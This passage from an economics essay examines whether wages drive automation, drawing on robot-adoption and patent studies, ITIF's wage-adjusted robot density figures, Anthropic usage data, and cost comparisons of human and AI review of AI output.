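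Companies may be able to change a rule just by threatening to leave. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that, before Colorado's 2024 AI law took effect, many people in the technology industry warned that it would make companies avoid the state. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with a law that omits the mandatory risk-management programs, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The warnings may not have been decisive, since consumer groups and businesses had negotiated for several years, but the companies won a narrower law without having to move.

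Once enforcement begins, researchers could test this view by studying national employers that use the same software and the same recruiters everywhere. If such an employer offered human review only to applicants in Colorado, that would suggest the law was the reason. If it offered the same review in states with no such rule, the law could not be the whole explanation, although a single procedure might be easier to run. If review almost never changed a decision for Colorado applicants, researchers would need to check a sample of the cases themselves to find out whether the software was nearly always right or the reviewers were approving its decisions without checking them.

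## Whether higher wages bring more automation

The price view depends on firms responding to wages. If factories bought no more machines when workers became more expensive, it would be hard to believe that offices drop reviewers for that reason. On the other views, firms may respond to wages, but something else limits how much. Most of the evidence comes from factories and farms, where machines were replacing people long before AI.

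Higher wages could affect which machines firms buy or which ones inventors develop. A firm can buy an existing machine soon after local wages rise, and the effect on purchases ends once every firm that wants the machine has one. An invention takes longer, but firms can then use it even in places where wages never rose.

### The theory of induced innovation

Induced innovation is the idea that an expensive input encourages inventions that use less of it. The economist John Hicks proposed it in *The Theory of Wages* in 1932, calling a change in the relative prices of inputs "a spur to invention". The historian H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American industry mechanized faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce and expensive.

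*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) collects historical arguments that wages affect whether people use machines. Robert Allen thinks the spinning jenny spread slowly in France and India because wages there were too low for it to save much money. Mark Elvin gives a similar reason why people in China stopped using a sophisticated fourteenth-century wheel for spinning hemp. But countries with different wages also differ in their fuel, land, schools and markets, so histories like these can't show that wages were the reason.

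The economist W. E. G. Salter argued in 1960 that high wages give a firm no special reason to look for labor-saving inventions. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, he reasoned, and a dollar saved on materials is worth as much as a dollar saved on labor.

Suppose a product takes $60 of labor and $40 of materials. For the same research budget, the firm can develop a process that uses 10% less labor, saving $6, or one that uses 20% less material, saving $8, so it chooses the second. If wages rise by half, labor costs $90 and the first process saves $9, so the firm switches. But if the second process saved 25% of the materials, or $10, the firm would still prefer it. Higher wages make labor-saving inventions more valuable, as Hicks thought, but the firm's choice also depends on what is easy to invent. Forty years after his book, Hicks wrote in *Los resortes del crecimiento económico* that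 he had moved away from the book's basic ideas on the subject.

Later theory put more weight on the size of the inventor's market. Scarce workers are expensive, so replacing them is more profitable, but an inventor whose machine needs workers to run it will sell fewer where workers are scarce. In the framework of *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001), a large rise in wages, like the one in continental Europe in the 1970s, can lead to technology that favors capital over labor.

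Acemoglu's 2010 paper gives a condition for when scarce labor encourages better technology. Let Y be the economy's output, L the amount of labor and θ the level of technology. The marginal product of labor, ∂Y/∂L, is what one more hour of work adds to output. Technology is "strongly labor saving" if improving it reduces that amount:

∂²Y / ∂L∂θ < 0

A technology is "strongly labor complementary" if improving it makes an extra worker more valuable. If improving it instead makes an extra worker less valuable, then having fewer workers makes the improvement more valuable. Scarce labor therefore encourages labor-saving technology and discourages labor-complementary technology. In a competitive labor market, a higher minimum wage has the same effect as a smaller supply of workers.

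Most standard models of economic growth assume that technology complements labor, so they predict that scarce labor slows progress. Acemoglu notes that the long rise in wages may make this the more plausible assumption. The main exceptions are models like Zeira's, in which machines take over tasks from people.

Review tools could be of either kind. In the earlier example, where each missed error cost $200, improving a machine check to catch 90% of errors instead of 50% reduced the value of an hour of human review from $24 to $4.80. That improvement saves labor, so a shortage of reviewers should encourage it. Suppose a developer instead sells software that highlights the relevant part of each source document, so that a reviewer needs 90 seconds per case instead of three minutes. An hour of review is then worth $48 instead of $24. A shortage of reviewers would leave this developer with fewer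 customers, even though each customer would want the software.

### Wages and the machines firms buy

Many researchers study whether higher wages bring more automation by looking at minimum wages, which no single firm controls. Comparing high-wage and low-wage firms would be misleading, because productive firms tend to pay more and also to buy more machines.

*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) links US Census records to data on the robots that individual plants imported between 1992 and 2021. The sample contained about 240,000 single-site manufacturing firms, according to *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A firm counted as an adopter once it started importing robots from suppliers in Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

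The researchers preferred to compare similar firms in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These firms have similar customers and local economies, but each state sets its own minimum wage. A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. Statewide results were similar, and the border result held after the researchers accounted for each firm's size, age and industry.

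An 8% increase relative to the average is much smaller than an increase of eight percentage points. Suppose 100 out of every 10,000 firms would adopt robots at a minimum wage of $10 an hour. If the minimum wage rises to $11, about 108 will, and the other 9,892 will not adopt them at either wage.

The elasticity of robot adoption with respect to the minimum wage is therefore about 0.8. This supports the weak claim about factor prices, at least for production workers, because it shows that wages influence what firms buy. It does little to test the strong claim, because firms making all-or-nothing decisions on price alone could produce the same modest average response, as in the earlier example of the bank's checkpoints.

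Adoption may respond more strongly to a firm's actual labor costs than to the minimum wage, since many factory workers earn more than the minimum. If a 10% higher minimum wage raised a factory's labor costs by only 2%, an 8% increase in adoption would imply an elasticity of 4 with respect to labor costs.

The border method has its critics. An influential 2010 study used it to compare restaurants and found no relationship between minimum wages and employment. In *What's Across the Border?*, Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) show that this result does not hold for commuting zones that cross state lines, which they consider a better definition of a local economy. They trace the difference to a bias in comparing county pairs. Their study concerns restaurant jobs, so it does not show whether the estimate for robots is too high or too low, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact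 figure.

The sample of single-site firms also leaves out the large carmakers, which run many plants, and import records can miss a firm that bought its robots from a US dealer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure what happened to workers afterward, and some firms that buy robots go on to employ more people.

Studies in other countries also find that minimum wages affect robot adoption, but mainly in certain kinds of firm. Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016. In *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024) compared firms that had many minimum-wage workers with firms that had few. They found no significant effect on robot imports overall, but they did find an effect among medium-sized firms and a larger one among firms with at least 250 employees. In these large firms, each additional percentage point in the share of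 staff on the minimum wage raised the probability of importing robots by 2.7%.

Fixed costs probably explain much of this pattern, as they did for the bakery that was too small for a vision system. In Akgunduz and colleagues' data, only 716 of 465,587 manufacturing firms had ever imported a robot, but these included 258 of the 2,006 largest. The response was also stronger in competitive industries, and among medium-sized and large firms it was stronger in those with more routine work.

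Deng and colleagues (2021) used Germany's introduction of a national minimum wage in 2015 as a similar test. Lichtenberg reports that plants with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs were the most likely to adopt robots in response. In China, Fan, Hu and Tang (2021) found that higher minimum wages made firms more likely to adopt robots between 2008 and 2012, especially productive and privately owned firms. *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also finds an effect on robot imports, using data from 2001 to 2012.

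Spending on information technology (IT) is closer than spending on robots to the automation that affects reviewers. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* applies the border method to the IT budgets of US establishments. After significant increases in a state's minimum wage, budgets rose by 22.4% of their previous average compared with those across the border. For a business with $10 million in revenue and an average budget, that would mean spending another $51,000 on top of $229,000. But a budget does not show what the software does, so a new system for scheduling shifts would count the same as one that replaced a clerk.

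### Wages and the machines inventors develop

The best evidence on invention comes from patents. Patent offices do not label inventions as automation, so Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, searched about 268,000 European machinery patent applications for terms such as "robot", "automation" and "numerical control" (the control of machine tools by computer). They then calculated how often these terms appeared in each technical category.

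In the top 5% of categories, at least 48% of patents used one of the terms. The researchers classified every patent in those categories as automation, even those that used none of the terms, because inventors often describe similar machines in different words. This method can misclassify an unusual patent, but it works for the many patents whose text the researchers did not have.

The next problem was to find the relevant wages. A company that makes factory equipment sells it in many countries, so its incentive to automate depends on what its customers pay their workers. The study estimates this as

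customers' wage = sum over countries of (country's share of the company's market × wage in that country)

The market shares are based mainly on where each company patented machinery between 1971 and 1994, since companies rarely pay for a patent in a country where they don't expect to sell. The wages are hourly labor costs in manufacturing in 41 countries from 1995 to 2009. The researchers compared these wages with patents filed two years later by 3,236 companies, which account for just over half of the world's automation patents in machinery.

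An earlier version of the study, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues' *Automating Labor* (2020), explains the comparison with two German companies. When low-skill wages rise in the United States, the company that sells more there should increase its automation patents more. Suppose one company has 60% of its market in the United States and the other 20%. If US low-skill wages rise by 10% and wages start out equal everywhere, the first company's customers pay about 6% more for labor and the second's pay 2% more. Since both companies are German, a tax change or a boom in Germany would not explain a difference between them.

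The final study finds that the elasticity of automation patents with respect to low-skill labor costs is between 2 and 5. If its customers' low-skill labor costs rose from $20 to $22 an hour, a company that would otherwise have filed 100 automation patents would file between about 121 and 161. Minimum wages have a broadly similar effect in the 22 countries with data, though estimates based only on foreign minimum wages are smaller and less certain.

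The same companies' other machinery patents, for things like lower energy use or better reliability, responded little or not at all to higher wages. If customers in high-wage countries had just been growing and buying more equipment of every kind, these patents should have increased too. The result is also evidence against Salter's view, at least for machinery, because higher wages changed which costs inventors tried to reduce. It fits Acemoglu's distinction, since higher wages mainly increased inventions that replace workers.

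Germany's Hartz reforms provide a test of whether cheaper labor leads to less automation. Between 2003 and 2005, the government reduced long-term unemployment benefits, deregulated temporary work, and cut social contributions for low-paid jobs, which tended to make low-skill labor cheaper. Hémous and colleagues studied companies outside Germany, which the reforms would affect mainly through their German customers. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patents grew 27% less at companies with a tenth of their market in Germany than at companies with none.

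The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size. Over roughly the same years, low-skill pay in Germany fell by about 12% relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world. For a company with a tenth of its market there, that is a change of only 1.2%. With the elasticity of 2.5 that the researchers use for comparison, its automation patents should have fallen by about 3%, far less than 27%. The gap between the two groups of companies also began to close after 2010, either because the effect of the reforms was temporary or because of the recession. Still, the companies most exposed to Germany had been increasing their automation patents until the reforms, and that trend then reversed relative to their other machinery patents.

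Inventors also learn from one another, so the effect can grow over time. In a simulation, a permanent 10% cut in high-skill workers' pay relative to low-skill workers' pay raised automation's share of machinery patents by an average of 4.3 percentage points between 1997 and 2011. More than half of that increase came from inventors building on earlier work.

Falling wages may not keep people in their jobs. If high wages lead a company to invent a machine, the machine will still be for sale after wages fall. Workers in low-wage countries can also face competition from machines developed for high-wage countries.

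### When the supply of workers changes

Researchers have also studied events that changed the number of available workers. Until the end of 1964, the bracero program allowed Mexican seasonal workers to work on US farms. The government ended the program to improve pay and conditions for American farm workers, and this excluded almost half a million Mexican workers. If farms had kept growing the same crops in the same way, wages should have risen most in the states that had relied on braceros.

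Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) tested this prediction with newly collected state-level data in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*. They found no detectable effect on farm wages or employment, and could rule out the wage increase that the theory predicted if technology did not change. They report that farmers instead adopted methods that needed less labor and changed which crops they grew.

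Studies that measure only wages could miss some of the pressure to automate. Fewer workers should mean higher wages, but if farmers can quickly switch to machines, wages may hardly move. Similarly, a bank that could not find enough people to review loan decisions might automate the reviews before raising pay.

The change in crops shows that employers can also respond by changing what they sell. A bank short of reviewers could stop offering complicated business loans and sell only standard ones that need less checking. It would then use fewer reviewers per loan, even though no machine had taken over any of their work.

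Hémous and colleagues discuss two other studies of labor supply that point in the same direction. Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020) used a German policy that determined where immigrants settled, and found that a larger supply of workers discouraged local automation inventions. Lewis (2011) found that US factories adopted fewer automation technologies where immigration had increased the number of low-skill workers relative to middle-skill ones. From his figures, Hémous and colleagues derive an elasticity of adoption of 3.6 with respect to the ratio of low-skill to high-skill pay. They warn that this calculation requires several assumptions, but the result is within the range they find for patents.

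### From factory workers to reviewers

Some of the machines in the patent study do replace people who check things. When Hémous and colleagues tested their classification on US industries between 1980 and 1998, they found that industries using more automation-intensive machinery had larger declines in "routine cognitive" work. This category covers jobs that require workers to meet set limits, tolerances or standards, which they link to inspection and control. For example, a machine that measures whether a bolt is the right width does part of an inspector's job.

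This is the factory evidence closest to human checkpoints, but it shows only that the two trends went together across industries, not that higher wages caused inspectors in particular to lose work. The width of a bolt also has a known standard, while reviewers of a legal contract or a medical recommendation often have to decide what would count as an error, which the machinery in the study could not have done for them.

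Lawyers, doctors and engineers who review AI output earn far more than the minimum wage, so the minimum-wage studies cover few people like them. In the patent study, higher pay for high-skill workers reduced automation inventions by about as much as higher pay for low-skill workers increased them, probably because factories need skilled people to program and maintain the machines.

AI could reverse that result for skilled reviewers, since it can do some of their work. But firms may need the same lawyers or engineers to write the standards for a machine check and judge whether it works. Higher pay would then raise both the saving from replacing a reviewer and the cost of developing the replacement. The University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology* reports that the researchers want further studies of how high-skill wages affect newer technologies such as AI.

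It is also hard to predict what happens to reviewers from the automation of production, because a human checkpoint exists only after a firm automates something. Higher wages can therefore create reviewing jobs before they eliminate them.

Suppose a clerk needs 4.8 minutes to enter an invoice, while software can read it for 80 cents. As in the original example, a reviewer spends three minutes on each invoice and prevents an average of $2.40 in losses. Assume software with a reviewer is as accurate as the clerk, and clerks and reviewers earn the same wage. The table shows the cost per invoice, including the extra losses if nobody checks the software.

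| Hourly wage | Clerk enters it | Software with a reviewer | Software alone | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.60 | $1.80 | $3.20 | Clerk |
| $30 | $2.40 | $2.30 | $3.20 | Software with a reviewer |
| $50 | $4.00 | $3.30 | $3.20 | Software alone |

At $20 an hour, the firm has no automated work to review. It buys the software and adds a human reviewer when the wage passes about $27, then drops the reviewer when the wage passes $48. A study of software purchases would record only the first change, since the firm already has the software when it drops the reviewer. A study that counted reviewers could find that higher wages increased their number or reduced it, depending on where wages started, even though the firm was minimizing its costs throughout.

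## What robot adoption across countries shows

If wages alone decided how much firms automate, the countries with the most expensive factory workers would have the most robots per worker. The usual measure of robot adoption is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The table below compares 2024 densities from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, with a 2012 index of manufacturing labor costs from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

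| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 | Hourly labor cost in manufacturing, 2011 (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 53 |
| Singapore | 818 | 64 |
| Germany | 449 | 133 |
| Japan | 446 | 101 |
| United States | 307 | 100 |
| China | 166 | Far below 100 |

Korea has four times as many robots per worker as the United States, although its labor cost about half as much in 2011. Korean labor costs had been catching up since the 1990s and have probably risen further, but they would have to be about four times the American level for robot density to be proportional to labor costs. Japan is similar. *Industrielle Arbeitskosten im internationalen Vergleich 2018*, from the Bavarian business association vbw, put industrial labor costs at 24.41 euros an hour in Japan and 33.49 euros in the United States. Japanese labor was 27% cheaper, yet Japan's robot density is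 now 45% higher.

Wages are a poor predictor of robot adoption within Europe too. An hour of factory work costs 54.6 euros in Denmark and 28.3 euros in Slovenia, according to Eurostat figures reported by Austria's chamber of commerce (WKO, 2026). Yet the two countries have similar robot densities, with 329 robots per 10,000 employees in Denmark and 315 in Slovenia.

Larger differences in wages seem to matter. Mexico has only 62 robots per 10,000 employees, and India had three in 2017. This fits the view that firms automate less where labor is cheaper, although poorer countries also have different industries and less money to invest.

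China has few robots per worker but buys more robots than the rest of the world combined. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The United States installed almost 38,500, Japan about 36,000, Korea 30,000 and Germany just under 25,000. Until recently the federation ranked China near the top for robots per worker, and in a widely cited calculation it was by far the world's most automated country relative to its wages.

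### Adjusting for wages

That calculation comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. ITIF's *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?*, published in 2018, compares countries by payback time, which is how long a robot takes to save its own cost in wages. ITIF assumed that a robot system costs $250,000 everywhere, runs two shifts a day and replaces two operators per shift, with a tenth of the labor kept on to run it. The higher the wage, the sooner the robot pays for itself. In effect, ITIF then calculated

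expected density = world average density / relative payback time

where relative payback time is a country's payback time divided by the average for the countries in the study. In Korea a robot paid for itself in 15 months, or 0.41 times the average. The world average density was then 85, so Korea's expected density was 85 / 0.41, or about 207. Its actual density was 710, about 3.4 times as high. This ratio of actual to expected density is a country's wage-adjusted robot adoption.

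ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) repeats the analysis with 2021 data. China had 8 times the expected robot density, Korea 4.8 times, Taiwan 3.2, Singapore 2.8 and the United States 0.7. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in the Robotics Industry?* (2024) raised China's figure to 12.5 times.

ITIF attributes China's lead to government policy rather than market forces, and wants the United States to respond with a 10% investment tax credit for manufacturers and more money for public robotics programs. ITIF was still calling for policies to spread robots in *A Time to Act* (2025), and its supporters include Rockwell Automation. An estimate that makes America look far behind helps ITIF's case, so the method should be examined closely.

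ITIF's formula has an elasticity of about one, so if wages double, payback time halves and the expected number of robots doubles. ITIF assumed this relationship rather than estimating it from data, and the price view does not require it. In the simplest version of that view, a firm buys no robots until the payback time is short enough and then buys all it can use, so expected density could be close to zero in one country and very high in another with slightly higher wages. A country can therefore be far from ITIF's prediction without contradicting the price view.

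Robot adoption can also be above or below the predicted level in both high-wage and low-wage countries. In the 2018 study, it was 84% below the expected level in Switzerland, where wages are among the world's highest, and 66% below in India.

The increase from 8 to 12.5 is also suspicious. China's reported density rose by only 22% between the two calculations, while its ratio rose by 56%, so something else must have changed. The most likely cause is the wage data, because ITIF combined sources that covered different years. If payback time is inversely proportional to wages, the first set of results implies that American factory wages were about 10 times Chinese ones, and the second implies 13 times. Chinese wages were rising fast then, so the gap is unlikely to have widened that much in a year.

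### How the Chinese anomaly shrank

A larger problem was the number of Chinese workers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put China's density at 470 for 2023, behind only Korea and Singapore. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, ameliakmichael calculated that, with about 1.76 million robots in China, this density implied about 37 million manufacturing workers. That is close to the number in a Chinese statistical category that leaves out private companies and rural ones. China's 2023 census counted 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people.

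In April 2026 the federation switched to newer Chinese employment data. It now puts China's density at 166 for 2024, which is 22nd in the world and about half the American level. It also reports that this was a 17% increase on the year before, which implies a density of about 142 for 2023 instead of 470. (Dividing 1.76 million robots by all 123 million workers, including the self-employed, gives 143.)

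Multiplying ITIF's results by 142/470, or about 0.3, gives a quick correction. It lowers China's ratio from 8 to about 2.4 on the 2021 data, and from 12.5 to about 3.8 in the later study.

These corrections are rough. They assume the federation missed the same share of Chinese workers in every year. The workers it missed may also earn less than those it counted, which would lower China's expected density and raise its ratio. The world average in ITIF's formula has also fallen, from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024, mostly because it now includes many more Chinese workers. A lower average reduces every country's expected density, so the quick correction cuts China's ratio too much.

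Combining the relative payback times implied by ITIF's 2021 results with the new densities allows for the change in the average. In 2021 China's density was 322 and the world average was 141, according to Robohub's *China overtakes USA in robot density*. A ratio of 8 between actual and expected density implies that a robot took 3.5 times as long to pay for itself in China as in the average country. With a world average of 132, China's expected density for 2024 is about 38, and its actual density of 166 is 4.4 times that.

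| Country | ITIF's ratio, 2021 data | Ratio with 2024 densities and the same relative payback times |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| China | 8 | 4.4 |
| Singapore | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| United States | 0.7 | 0.8 |

China still has several times as many robots as the formula predicts, partly because it has added them so quickly since 2021. But Korea is now further from its predicted number than China is, so an explanation that applies only to China, such as the Communist Party's industrial policy, can't account for the overall pattern.

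China's larger workforce also helps explain its 59% share of new robots. Based on the employment figures in ameliakmichael's post, Chinese factories installed about 29 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025, compared with about 30 in American factories and about 36 in Japanese ones. Relative to its workforce, China is automating about as fast as the United States, which is still surprising for a country with much lower wages, but much less surprising than a ratio of 12.5.

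### Subsidies, industries and aging

Chinese governments subsidize robots heavily, though nobody seems to know the total. Guangdong province announced plans worth about $135 billion to help firms replace workers with machines, and Anhui announced $86 billion for industrial upgrading. ITIF itself calls the accuracy of such figures "perhaps dubious" and notes that the Boston Consulting Group reported only about $6 billion in subsidies. At ITIF's price of $250,000 per system, $6 billion would pay for 24,000 systems, fewer than China installed in an average month of 2025, while Guangdong's plan alone would pay for 540,000.

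Chinese robots are also cheaper than European and Japanese ones, by 30% according to an estimate ITIF quotes, but ITIF's formula assumes the same price in every country. If whole systems in China cost 30% less and the government paid a fifth of the remaining cost, the payback time would fall by 44% and China's ratio would drop from 4.4 to about 2.5. This calculation probably overstates the effect of cheaper robots, since foreign suppliers still sold 45% of the robots China installed in 2025.

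Subsidies and cheap machines are evidence that wages alone don't decide how much firms automate. But they are consistent with the strong claim about factor prices, because that claim covers the cost of machines as well as labor, and a subsidy lowers the price a firm pays for a robot.

Wages also matter within China. Stanford SCCEI's *Rise of the Robots in China* summarizes research by Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019), who surveyed more than 2,000 Chinese manufacturers. They attribute the country's robot boom to rising wages, a shortage of workers and government policy. A manager who expects wages to keep rising will buy a robot sooner than today's wage would justify. If wages rise by 10% a year, a robot that would take five years to pay for itself at constant wages does so in about four and a quarter.

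A country's mix of industries also affects its robot density, because carmakers and electronics firms use far more robots than most manufacturers. Suppose car plants have 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers and all other factories have 150. A country with 5% of its factory workers in car plants would have a density of about 218, while one with 20% would have 420, even if both paid the same wages. Korea has large car and electronics industries, which probably explains part of its lead.

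ITIF doubts that cars explain much of the difference between countries, because the United States, France, Canada and other countries with low ratios have substantial car industries. That objection doesn't cover electronics, the largest buyer of robots in China. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the electrical and electronics industry installed 27% of China's new robots in 2025 and the car industry 22%. A better test would compare factories that make the same product in different countries.

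Aging is another explanation. Middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, so a country with fewer of them has more reason to buy machines. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo measure aging by the ratio of workers over 56 to those between 21 and 55. They find that it accounts for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption among countries. Korea and China are aging faster than the United States.

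ITIF cites an early version of the paper and considers the correlation too weak to explain the large gaps ITIF found. This is a fair point about Korea's and China's ratios, since aging accounts for only 35% of the variation. ITIF adds that its analysis already includes wages, but it uses average pay, which can hide a shortage of the particular workers that robots replace. To the extent that aging makes those workers more expensive, aging too affects robot adoption through prices.

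The country data are hard to reconcile with the idea that wages alone determine automation. They are much weaker evidence against the broader claim that the relative costs of labor and capital determine it, because nobody has measured what a robot costs after subsidies in each country, or what firms pay the workers it would replace.

### From robots to reviewers

A comparison of reviewers across countries would avoid one of these problems. AI developers charge businesses by the amount of text their models process, usually at similar rates everywhere, so a machine check that costs five cents in a rich country should cost about the same in a poor one. Wages differ much more. A three-minute human check costs $1.50 where reviewers earn $30 an hour and 15 cents where they earn $3. If cost determines whether humans stay in the loop, human checkpoints should last longest in countries with low wages.

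However, low wages protect reviewers only if errors are expensive relative to those wages, and errors can cost less in a poor country. In the earlier example, a missed error cost $200, and a reviewer working after a machine check prevented $1.20 of losses per case. That is less than the $1.50 a reviewer costs in the richer country but well above the 15 cents in the poorer one. If invoices in the poorer country are a tenth of the size, a missed error might cost only $20. The reviewer then prevents 12 cents of losses per case, and firms in both countries drop the check.

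Firms can also hire reviewers abroad, so local wages may be a poor measure of what they pay for review. If most firms could hire from the same pool of reviewers, the number of human checkpoints might hardly differ between countries, even if firms decided how many to use on price alone.

A carmaker that lays off its welders has to buy robots to keep making cars, so robot statistics capture much of this change. But a firm can drop a human check without replacing it, so researchers who counted sales of AI checking tools would miss every firm that stopped checking altogether.

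A firm that buys a robot keeps most of the savings, at least until competition forces it to lower its prices, but the benefits of having a person check an automated system often go to people outside the firm. Firms could therefore pay for too few checks even in a country where they buy as many robots as are worth having.

The amount of work to review is not fixed either. ITIF's calculation starts with a given number of operators and estimates how many a robot can replace, but AI agents create more work for reviewers as they produce more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with the company's staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced, and the whole week if that output doubled.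 Employees have responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring it as a whole.

Aging may also affect the supply of reviewers differently from the supply of factory workers. It reduces the number of middle-aged factory workers but increases the number of people with decades of professional experience. If some of these people are willing to review AI output instead of retiring, an aging country could be short of welders but have plenty of reviewers.

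### Where people delegate to AI

Data on how people use AI are more relevant to the question than data on robots. Anthropic's regular Economic Index reports divide people's conversations with its Claude models into automation, in which the user hands Claude a task with little further input, and augmentation, in which the user works through the task with Claude or learns from it.

Claude costs about the same everywhere, but an hour of a person's time is worth more in a rich country. If the price view is right, people in rich countries should use Claude more and hand over more of each task to save time.

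The first prediction holds. In its September 2025 report, based on a million conversations, Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person uses Claude about 0.7% more per person. This may be partly because rich countries have better internet access and more office jobs.

The second prediction fails, because people in countries that use Claude more tend to delegate less. Some of this could reflect what they use it for, since programmers delegate more readily than people who want advice. Anthropic therefore compared each country's actual automation with the amount its mix of tasks would predict, and the pattern remained. Each additional point on Anthropic's usage index went with about 3.1 percentage points less automation. A country scores 1 on the index if it uses Claude as much as its working-age population would predict. The United States scored 3.62 and India 0.27, so with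 the same mix of tasks, Americans would be expected to delegate about 10 percentage points less than Indians.

Anthropic (2026) found the same pattern in conversations from November 2025. In countries with higher use, which tend to be richer, people automated less and gave Claude less freedom to make decisions. The relationship was not significant among US states, where incomes vary less. People still delegate a great deal in the countries that use Claude most. Australia had the highest use per person in mid-2026, and augmentation made up only 54.5% of its use, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026).

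Anthropic has no firm explanation but suggests that culture or economic conditions might play a part, or that early adopters in each country are more willing to delegate. In a survey of Claude users (Anthropic, 2026), those in high-income countries put the share of their work that AI could do alone about 10 percentage points lower than other users did. Their jobs may involve more judgment, or their mistakes may be more expensive, which would give them good reason to stay involved even though their time costs more. That would fit the keep-or-drop rule, in which a high wage counts against keeping a reviewer but a high loss per error counts in favor. It would also fit the view that people stay because machines still make errors.

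None of this shows that people in rich countries check AI output more. Anthropic's definition of automation includes conversations in which the user reviews the output, such as by reading an email Claude has edited and asking for a more casual version. A user might also discuss a plan with Claude at length, which counts as augmentation, and then use a figure from it without checking. The data also include personal conversations and homework, where no firm is paying anyone to review the output.

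The country comparisons also cover only people who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps. Businesses that build Claude into their software delegate far more. In August 2025, 77% of their requests showed automation, compared with about half of conversations in the app. Their use responded only weakly to cost: among otherwise similar tasks, they used Claude 0.29% less for those that cost 1% more. Anthropic concluded that a task's value and how well Claude could do it mattered more. This gives some support to the weak claim about prices, although it compares different tasks at one time and doesn't show what firms would do if prices fell. Anthropic did not break down this business use by country. Such a breakdown would have been more informative about human checkpoints, since output from these systems often goes straight to customers or into other software.

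## What a human check costs against a machine check

In the examples so far, a human check costs $1.50 and a machine check costs five cents. In practice the gap can be much wider or narrower, depending on what the reviewer has to read and which model does the checking.

### Prices for the same check

Content moderation allows a direct comparison because people and models can judge the same videos. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) had both check 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram for material that some advertisers avoid, such as alcohol, scenes of war or content for children. Professional reviewers watched up to a minute of each video, and their time cost $974 in total, or 65 cents per video. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, 65 cents pays for just under two minutes. Each of the six models cost between $25 and $459 for the whole set, or between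 1.7 and 31 cents per video.

The table compares the reviewers with three of the models. The error counts are estimates from the published accuracy rates, to the nearest five.

| Who checks | Cost per video | Risky videos missed, out of 823 | Safe videos wrongly flagged, out of 677 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 65 cents | 25 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.8 cents | 20 | 155 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.8 cents | 40 | 115 |
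| GPT-4o | 28 cents | 145 | 45 |

Flash-Lite costs about $946 less than the reviewers for the whole set but makes about 115 more mistakes. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewers are better value when a mistake costs more than about $8, even though they cost 35 times as much per video. For an advertiser who cares only about missing risky videos, Gemini 2.0 Flash is the better choice, because it misses slightly fewer than the reviewers at a seventeenth of the price.

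A firm can also use the model as a filter and have people review only what it flags. On these videos that would save just 30%, because more than half of them are risky. If only 5% were risky, Gemini 2.0 Flash would flag about a quarter of all the videos, and the combined check would cost about 21 cents per video.

Lower wages could reverse the ranking. A reviewer who worked equally well for a tenth of the pay would cost 6.5 cents per video, less than a quarter of GPT-4o's price. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so a firm buying a machine check today would face different prices and error rates.

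The gap is wider for long documents. In OpenAI's *GDPval*, assessing one deliverable took $86 of an expert's time. Having an expert produce one cost $361, about 474 times as much as using GPT-5, which implies that GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per deliverable. If having a model grade a deliverable costs as much as having it produce one, the human check costs more than a hundred times as much as the machine check.

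OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts on 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another on 71%. A firm that replaced its experts with such a grader would save about $85 per case and lose five percentage points of agreement. But agreeing with the experts does not guarantee accuracy, since they disagree with one another 29% of the time. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

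Short human approvals are much cheaper. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking AI spending, gives the hypothetical example of a reviewer who earns $35 an hour and spends two minutes on each action an agent proposes. Each approval costs $35 × 2/60, or $1.17, and CloudZero puts specialist review at five to ten times that rate. It estimates that an agent completes a task for between 10 cents and $2, so a check can cost more than the work.

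### How many cases need a person

The cost of human review also depends on how many cases a person has to see. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. For each agent, they looked for the cheapest rule that still met a reliability target when deciding which audits to send to a clinician.

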